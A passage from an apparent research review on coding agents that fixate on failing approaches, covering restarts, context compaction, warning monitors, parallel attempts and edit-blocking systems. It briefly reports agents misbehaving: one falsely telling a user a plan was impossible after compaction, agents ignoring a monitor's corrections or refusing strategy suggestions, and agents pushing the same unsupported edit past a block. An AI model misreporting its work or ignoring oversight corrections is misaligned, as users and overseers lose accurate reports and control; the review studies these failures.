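All nine models did better with the later restart. With the earlier one, Codestral and Devstral each fell by 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rise from 84.1% to 92.1% amounts to 13 problems, and Llama 3.1's gain to 16. Gains that large are worth taking seriously, but Adnan and Kuhn report only one result for each condition, so gains of a few problems could be luck. Restarting also saved computation. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used about 89,000 tokens with restarts and 108,289 without.

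There is no comparison with six separate attempts at each problem. Those attempts might have done as well as a carefully timed restart, since a restart is partly another separate attempt.

The models and the benchmark are also dated. Most of the models are small, and HumanEval was already too easy for the best one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved every problem within about two attempts and so left no decline to measure.

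### Why a falling success rate doesn't prove fixation

Success rates fall even when no attempt influences the next, so the decline alone does not establish Adnan and Kuhn's interpretation that models keep exploiting a failing approach.

Suppose a model solves easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and every try is independent. Out of 100 problems, half of them easy, the first try solves 45 on average, leaving 10 easy ones and 45 hard ones. The second try solves an average of 8 easy ones and 4.5 hard ones, or 23% of the 55 left. The third try solves 13% of what remains. The success rate approaches 10% because the model solves most of the easy problems early, so later tries are mostly on hard ones.

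This model has no memory between tries, so it can't be fixated. But an exponential curve fits its first six success rates with an R² of about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit, and Adnan and Kuhn rate 0.9 or higher as excellent. So a good fit to their curve is not evidence of fixation.

The restart results are better evidence. In the invented example, clearing the context would gain nothing, because every try is already a fresh start. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Llama 3.1 gained a lot from it, so for them a new attempt must have been more likely to work than another round of debugging. Fixation may be the reason, but small models may also be bad at using error messages, in which case debugging was unlikely to help even in the first round.

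### When to restart

An agent should restart when a new context gives it a better chance than the old one. Both chances have to take account of the failures so far, F:

restart if P(success | new context, F) > P(success | old context, F)

The failures affect both chances of success because the problem stays the same after a restart, and repeated failure suggests that it is hard. Each chance is the average of the success rates for the different types of problem in that context, weighted by how probable each type is given the failures.

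In the example with independent tries, only 5% of the problems still unsolved after two tries are easy. A fresh start on these problems succeeds 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 13% of the time, the same as another try in the old context. A developer who compared that 13% with the model's original 45% would expect a restart to more than triple the success rate, but the restart would not improve it.

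Now suppose that a failed first try does fixate the model. In the old context, its later tries succeed on only 20% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones, while a new context restores the original 80% and 10%. After the first try and one more have failed, the chance that the problem is easy is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 16%

Another try in the old context then succeeds about 7% of the time, while a fresh start succeeds about 21% of the time. The agent should restart, but its chance of success is still less than half what it was at the beginning.

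A restarted agent may also need many steps to get back to where it was. For long tasks, restarting and continuing should therefore be compared by how likely each is to finish within the remaining steps. Shen and colleagues' reruns come close to measuring this. Restarting was clearly right in their scikit-learn run, where fresh starts usually succeeded after continuations had stopped doing so. In the matplotlib run, fresh starts rarely succeeded either. An agent in the middle of either run would have had difficulty telling which situation it was in.

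A developer can estimate in advance the chances of success from restarting and from continuing by taking many runs that have failed equally often, restarting a random half, and letting the rest continue. Comparing the two groups would also show directly how much harm the old context does, which a decay curve can't.

### What a reset loses

Many agents go through a partial reset in ordinary use. When a session no longer fits in the context, the program replaces the older part with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Developers call this compaction. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied how compaction affects an agent's plan.

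A user of Pi, a program for running coding agents, found that text copied from the screen contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, which used the model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could fix this by accessing the object that runs Pi's screen and changing its copy function. The agent's context was compacted before it had written any code for the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that an extension could not change the copying.

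Woolford and Suzuki went back to the moment before compaction and ran the session forward many times, using different methods.

| What the agent had after compaction | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Its own visible messages in full and a short trace of every tool call | 24 of 35 |
| A digest made by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

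In the most successful method, the agent could also look up removed material, including its earlier reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, it still kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs. The researchers repeated this version with GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, compared with none of 20 with a model-written summary.

Agents mostly lost the plan because they came to believe that an extension could not reach the copy function, a doubt they had already raised and settled before compaction. Some agents with the full history also raised it again, but the answer was still in their context and they usually settled it within a step or two.

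The summaries could cause this false belief. In 26 of the 35 runs with a model-written summary, the model stated flatly that the plan was impossible, although it had earlier concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated the statement as something they had checked themselves. With Qwen, though, negative summaries had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents overcame them.

The agents' expectations affected how they read the code. Across all the compaction methods tested with Qwen, agents that had the plan in mind when they reread the main file kept the plan in 65 of 76 runs. Agents that reread the file without the plan in mind kept the plan in 38 of 86. This looks like the attention bias in chess, except that here the expectation led to the better solution. Woolford and Suzuki found the pattern by exploring their data afterwards, and agents that worked more carefully may also have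 been more likely to recover the plan early.

All of this comes from a single session, which the researchers picked because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the numbers don't measure how often compaction destroys plans in general. Woolford also designed the method that did best, although the researchers registered their main tests in advance and the scorers didn't know which method had produced each result.

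For lock-in, the bigger limitation is that the agents lost a good plan. Compaction might also help an agent abandon a bad one. But many of these agents immediately replaced the right plan with a false belief and kept that belief until they reported to the user, so losing history doesn't reliably leave an agent open-minded.

#### What developers tell an agent after compaction

Woolford and Suzuki recorded the message that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave its model after compaction in November 2026. The message includes a warning that the summary may be out of date, the location of the full transcript, and a request to continue "as if the break never happened". That is good advice for an agent with a sound plan, but an agent that had been patching `invoice.py` would keep patching it.

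A warning about missing history can change what an agent looks for. When Woolford and Suzuki's method included a warning that listed what had been removed and how to get it back, eight of the agents' 37 lookups were about their design or earlier decisions. Six of those returned the original plan, and five of the six agents that received it used it at once and kept it. Without the warning, none of the 37 lookups was about a decision. Agents kept the plan in 24 of 35 runs with the warning and 20 of 35 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

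### What to clear and what to keep

If someone clears the invoice agent's context after its third failed patch but leaves the patches in `invoice.py`, the agent starts with altered code and no record of who altered it or why. Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can be worse than keeping the history, so a fresh start should restore the files as well. But then the agent has no record that it already tried changing how dates print, and it may write the same three patches again.

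A compromise is to keep what the agent observed and delete what it concluded. A note for the new context could list the three changes to `invoice.py`, say that the test failed each time with the same wrong date, and include the failure message that names `orders.py`. It would leave out the agent's explanations of why the fault must be in the printing code. A sliding window, by contrast, drops both observations and conclusions once they are old enough. Keeping only the observations fits Smith and Blankenship's results, in which people did better when they forgot the misleading cue but still had the problem in front of them. None of these experiments tested such a note on an agent, and whoever writes it has to separate observations from conclusions. If the stuck agent writes it, it may record its diagnosis as a fact.

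A fresh start also doesn't change a preference that comes from training. If Codex CLI chose its default kind of fine-tuning as often as it did in Lim and colleagues' data, there would be about a one-in-three chance that ten fresh starts would all begin with that default. People have the same problem with old habits. A short break may weaken a water-jar formula that someone learned ten minutes ago, but it won't make a chess expert forget the smothered mate.

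## Forcing the search for alternatives

If an agent would choose the same approach again after a fresh start, something has to make it consider another one. The mildest method is a warning, which the agent can ignore. Other methods require the agent to make several separate attempts, block its edits until it has seen more of the evidence, or send it back to the step where the run went wrong. Any of these methods can pull an agent away from an approach that would have worked.

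### Warnings

In his water jar experiments, Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth puzzle to remind them to stay alert. More than half of them then used the short method on the remaining puzzles. The warning probably helped, because schoolchildren he tested under ordinary conditions used the long formula in about 70% of their answers to the test puzzles. The comparison is rough, since the groups may have differed in other ways.

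Many people kept using the formula despite the warning. Some took the warning as just more words to remember, and it gave no hint about where to look for another method. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* cites eye-tracking work in which people who never switched methods kept their attention on the parts of the puzzle that the usual solution needs. Luchins gave college students a more specific instruction in advance, telling them to use the direct method so that they would avoid the children's mistakes, but they still kept using the formula when he stressed speed.

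An agent's own behavior can trigger a warning. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs alongside its coding agents. Every few steps, a second model reads the agent's record and looks for loops, departures from the user's instructions and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, it adds a correction to the agent's context, such as an instruction to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. Wink treats repeated edits to one file as a sign of a loop, so it would probably flag the agent working on the invoice bug.

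Agents recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs with one correction and 79% of 5,360 runs with several, according to a model used to judge the results. For loops, the rates were 94% with one correction and 74% with several. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of the runs that had not recovered but did not report its size. Agents ignored the correction in 37% of the sample, the most common reason for not recovering. If the sample is typical, agents ignored corrections in about 6% of corrected runs.

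These recovery rates overstate what the corrections achieved. A run counted as recovered if the flagged behaviour stopped and the work moved on during the next 15 steps, whether or not the agent completed the task. Some agents had already recovered when a late correction arrived. In a controlled comparison, the system looked for problems in two sets of runs but sent corrections in only one. It found a problem in 15.1% of its checks in the runs with corrections and 18.6% in the runs without. Some of the remaining problems were unavoidable, because a correction can't prevent the first problem in a run.

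The cost was low. In a 15-day trial, sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often.

Wink's corrections mostly address execution errors, such as wrong tool arguments or opening the same file repeatedly. Lim and colleagues' research agents accepted every suggestion about execution and refused every one about strategy. Wink's recovery rates therefore don't show how often a warning would make an agent give up a wrong diagnosis.

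### Separate attempts

ParaThinker is an example of parallel reasoning, in which a model works along several paths and then combines the results. The paths all come from the same model, so they have the same preferences. If the model chooses approach i with probability pᵢ, then two separate attempts use the same approach with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model chooses one approach 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two independent attempts will use the same approach in 82% of cases.

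*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in a small model trained to split its reasoning into two paths. GPT-5 mini rated how similar the two paths were in 1,156 such splits from mathematics problems. In 61.81% of the pairs, the similarity was at least 0.9 out of 1, which makes them near-duplicates by its ratings.

This can happen because of how the model was trained. Its main reward was for a correct final answer, whichever paths led to it. Each reward strengthened the approach that had worked, and did so in every path because one model writes them all. Nothing rewarded the model for keeping a second approach available. The overlap does no harm when the shared approach is right, but the extra path then adds little.

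Paths can also share a mistake that the model made before they split. In one problem, the model had to find how many complex numbers satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. It made an algebra mistake before the split, and both paths repeated it and reached eight solutions instead of the correct seven.

#### Training for different paths

Qian and colleagues added a small reward for paths that begin with different tokens. On a scale from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common), the average difference in wording between paths then rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93, depending on the test. The average of seven accuracy scores rose only from 49.3% to 51.3%.

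The largest reported gain was on AIME 2024, where the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 37.1% to 43.3%, or about two problems out of 30. Elsewhere, the paper gives 40.2% instead of 43.3%. On AIME 2025, the model solved 57.0% of problems at least once in 256 tries, up from 50.9% before the change. A model trained to reason along a single path solved 56.0%, so the new reward may mainly have restored variety that the parallel training had removed.

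A different first token doesn't guarantee a different approach. In Qian and colleagues' example of a success, the new model solves the complex-number problem correctly, but both of its paths start from the equation r⁵ = r and find the same two values for r. One finds them by factoring, and the other adds an imprecise remark about geometry.

The new model used 4.9% fewer tokens per problem than the earlier parallel model. Its accuracy on a single try was slightly lower with four paths than with two in all three tests where Qian and colleagues compared the two settings.

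#### Debate

Multi-agent debate requires disagreement. In Liang and colleagues' version, one copy of a model defends an answer, another must argue against it, and a third judges. This did better than self-reflection on their trick questions. But an opponent that must always object will also object to correct answers, which may be why the debating system in the *MedEinst* tests got fewer of the ordinary cases right.

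The debaters can also share a premise that neither questions. Two copies could argue about whether the invoice code should convert time zones before or after it formats the date, when the bug is in a different file. The developer could give the copies different starting assumptions, for example by telling one to assume that `invoice.py` is correct.

### Evidence before an edit

ECLoop, the system from *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* that holds back edits until an agent has examined enough of the code, works in six steps:

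1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code. It lists what the agent should see before making an edit or submitting its work. For example, the agent may have to read every function that calls the one it wants to change.
2. ECLoop matches each item on the list to actual functions and files, and drops any item it can't check. Some matches have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then does ECLoop know which function the agent wants to change.
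3. As the agent works, ECLoop records which code it opens, what it searches for and which commands it runs. Fixed rules decide when an item is complete, so the agent can't complete one by claiming to have looked.
4. ECLoop keeps the agent informed of the items still missing.
5. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, ECLoop checks the items that apply to it. If any are missing, it blocks the action and lists them. It never blocks reading, searching or diagnostic commands.
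6. After blocking the same action three times, ECLoop lets it through and records which evidence was missing.

The researchers tested it on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with two models in two agent frameworks.

| Model and framework | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
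| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

Agents don't always get the same result twice, so some runs would have changed in each direction by chance, but the net gains are too large to be due to chance. Letting the agent review and revise its finished patch up to three times, as in Self-Refine, lowered the score by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 points for MiniMax-M2.5.

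ECLoop also reduced token use by 1.4% to 12.1%, even counting the call that writes the list. Apparently, avoiding unproductive edits saved more tokens than the extra reading used. The main drawback was the loss of nine to 16 successes in each setup, which the researchers trace to agents that kept proposing the same unsupported edit until ECLoop allowed it.

Blocking edits seems to matter more than giving advice. On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 63 when ECLoop blocked edits without keeping it informed of the missing items, and 58 when ECLoop kept it informed but didn't block edits. The difference between 63 and 58 could be due to chance, but it agrees with Lim and colleagues' mid-run forks, in which agents changed strategy when told to but not when only asked to reconsider.

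ECLoop makes an agent look further but doesn't make it consider a second diagnosis. For the invoice bug, a good list would require the agent to read the code that the failing test runs, which would lead it to `orders.py`. But the same model writes both the list and the edits. If it attributes the bug to the printing code based on the bug report, the list may cover only evidence about printing. ECLoop also can't check whether the agent understood what it read.

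### Going back to the earliest error

When a run has gone wrong, some of the work may still be worth keeping. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding the earliest step that the results contradict, keeping everything before it and rewriting the rest.

The agent first writes a plan of what each step should produce. After every three rounds of tool calls, it compares the results with the plan. If a tool call fails, the agent is prompted to explain the failure, name a completely different way to get the information, and not repeat the same query. This can happen up to three times. Before it answers, the agent checks its work against every requirement in the request. When a requirement is unmet, PIVOT traces the failure to the step that caused it and keeps the revised run only if it comes closer to meeting the requirements.

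How well this works depends on who finds the unmet requirements. In the self-judged version, the agent does. In the supervised version, the benchmark's own checker names each unmet requirement, such as a hotel outside the price range, without saying how to meet it. These are the scores for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Task | Without PIVOT | Self-judged | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning purchases | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |
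| Planning trips | 86.0% | 89.3% | 96.2% |
| GAIA research questions | 57.0% | 64.8% | 71.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 94% comes from the supervised version, which nearly doubled the score for purchases. Without the checker, the score on the same 120 tasks rose by five points, or six tasks. The self-judged version still improved on the plain agent in all 15 combinations of model and task, so PIVOT doesn't depend entirely on supervision. Zhang and colleagues call the supervised version an upper bound, since an agent in ordinary use rarely has an exact checker.

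Going back to the error may not be the main source of the gains. On the trip-planning task, removing the stage that looks for the error lowered the average score of five models by 4.2 points, while removing the final check lowered it by 13.3. In 27 failed trips whose plans contradicted a tool's output, the agent had found the correct value but wrote a wrong one when it put the plan together.

The evidence for keeping the sound part of a run is more direct. Given the same diagnosis, repairing the existing run scored 5.6 points higher than replanning from the original request. PIVOT also used a fifth to a third as many extra tokens per solved task as rival methods. It helped least on GAIA, where the agent often lacked information that its tools couldn't find, so going back and repeating the search would not have worked.

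If an agent's first decision was wrong, going back to it preserves little work. The agent with the invoice bug would keep the test's output and discard all three patches, which is almost the same as starting over with a note of what it had observed.

### Switching too soon

An agent can also abandon a good approach before testing it properly. The research agent that discarded six approaches in 14 hours may have done this. But most of the evidence comes from models solving mathematics problems in a single long answer.

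Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview started soundly by recognising that the two equations it was given describe ellipses, but it then moved through 24 more lines of thought, used about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a guess. On AIME 2024, the reasoning models' wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than their right ones.

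This doesn't show that switching caused the errors. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also found more premature switching in wrong answers, but it found more on harder problems too, and those produce more wrong answers whatever the model does.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate giving up on a good idea from never having one. They had two other models judge whether each abandoned line of thought could have led to the right answer, and reported that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one that could. This figure is probably too high. The judges knew the right answer, and in a test they wrongly approved 18.2% of bad lines of thought. If their mistakes were independent, they would approve at least one of six bad lines with probability

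1 − 0.818⁶ = 70%

so an answer with no good ideas at all could easily look like a case of underthinking.

In a more convincing test, Wang and colleagues changed how often the models switched between lines of thought by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each one. On AIME 2024, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switches must have been premature. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its use of switching words fell by more than half.

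A prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway lowered its accuracy to 72.4%. Simply telling a model to persist seems no more reliable than telling it to reconsider. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may switch approaches more sensibly.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

Intervening in an agent's run can do more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failed one as riskier 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and had the agent try again, or added a warning.

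On questions that require facts from several documents, MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64.0% correctly without the intervention and at most 38.5% with any version of it. Accuracy fell much less for GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-8B, but no version improved it. On household tasks, where Qwen3-8B usually failed, the warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Zhang's formula for revised answers applies to interventions too. If r is the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures, then intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate without it, p, is high enough:

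p > d / (r + d)

The table compares the critic with ECLoop. The ECLoop rates follow from the results above, and the critic's rates come from a pilot with 50 household tasks.

| Intervention | Failures recovered (r) | Successes spoiled (d) | Helps if the agent fails more than | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, Qwen3-8B | 12% | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| ECLoop, GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 31% | 3% | 9% | 44% |
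| ECLoop, GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 23% | 8% | 26% | 60% |
| ECLoop, MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 27% | 2% | 8% | 24% |
| ECLoop, MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 28% | 3% | 9% | 25% |

With the critic's rates, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose 29 points. ECLoop would help in almost any setting where agents fail regularly, if its rates stayed the same. The models and tasks differ, so the table can't show exactly why ECLoop does less damage. One likely reason is that ECLoop prompts the agent for specific missing evidence and leaves its approach alone, while the critic reports only that failure is likely.

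More detailed criticism can do more harm than a generic warning. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation based on the run, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, while MiniMax-M2.1's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Models that give criticism too much weight, as Gemma did, may abandon a sound approach more readily when the criticism sounds well informed.

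On the document questions, all the spoiled runs came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Undoing its first action made it discard that answer and start needless searches. For Qwen3-8B, allowing intervention only after step 5 gave 53% accuracy, compared with 51% when the critic could intervene at any time.

Unnecessary corrections can do more harm to capable agents because more of their runs are already good. Zhang and colleagues found that the critic in SE-Agent, a competing method to PIVOT, became less reliable as the agents improved. With the weakest agent, 99% of the faults it reported were real, compared with only 49% with the strongest. It made 95 unnecessary corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's work, and 40 of them lowered the score.

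A better critic would solve only part of the problem. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would have failed would have gained 4.0 to 7.7 points on the document questions, while making two full attempts and always choosing the better one would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. Both estimates depend on perfect judgement, and two attempts cost about twice as much as one. If a developer can afford two attempts and can reliably compare the results, letting both finish is probably safer than interrupting one.

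### What should trigger a switch

The number of failed attempts is a poor trigger by itself. In the earlier calculation, three failures lowered the invoice agent's confidence from 60% to 16%, because each patch had an even chance of working if the diagnosis was right. If a correct diagnosis would produce a working patch only one time in five, the same three failures should lower it only to

(0.6 × 0.8³) / (0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4) = 43%

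An agent should therefore persist longer with an approach that is hard to carry out, such as reinforcement learning, than with one that should have worked by now.

The kind of failure also matters. An agent has reason to doubt its approach when the same wrong date appears after two different patches, when an error message names a file it has never opened, or when its score has stopped rising. The underthinking results suggest that the model's own impulse to try something else is a weak trigger. A critic's prediction of failure without evidence is also a weak trigger.

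When one of these signs appears, the safest response is usually to make the agent test its diagnosis before making it switch approaches. After a second identical failure, the program could block further edits to the same file until the agent has written down another possible cause and made an observation that would distinguish the two. This would combine ECLoop's blocking with a requirement to consider an alternative. None of these experiments tested that combination, but it should disrupt few runs that were going well, because the agent keeps its work and changes course only if the observation goes against its diagnosis.

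In training research, the best test may be to save the best model so far and briefly try the other strategy. The agent with the invoice bug could check the date in the saved order before the invoice code reads it. The date is already wrong there, so the agent would have to look for the bug outside `invoice.py`. If the date had been right, the agent could have returned to its patches after losing a step or two.
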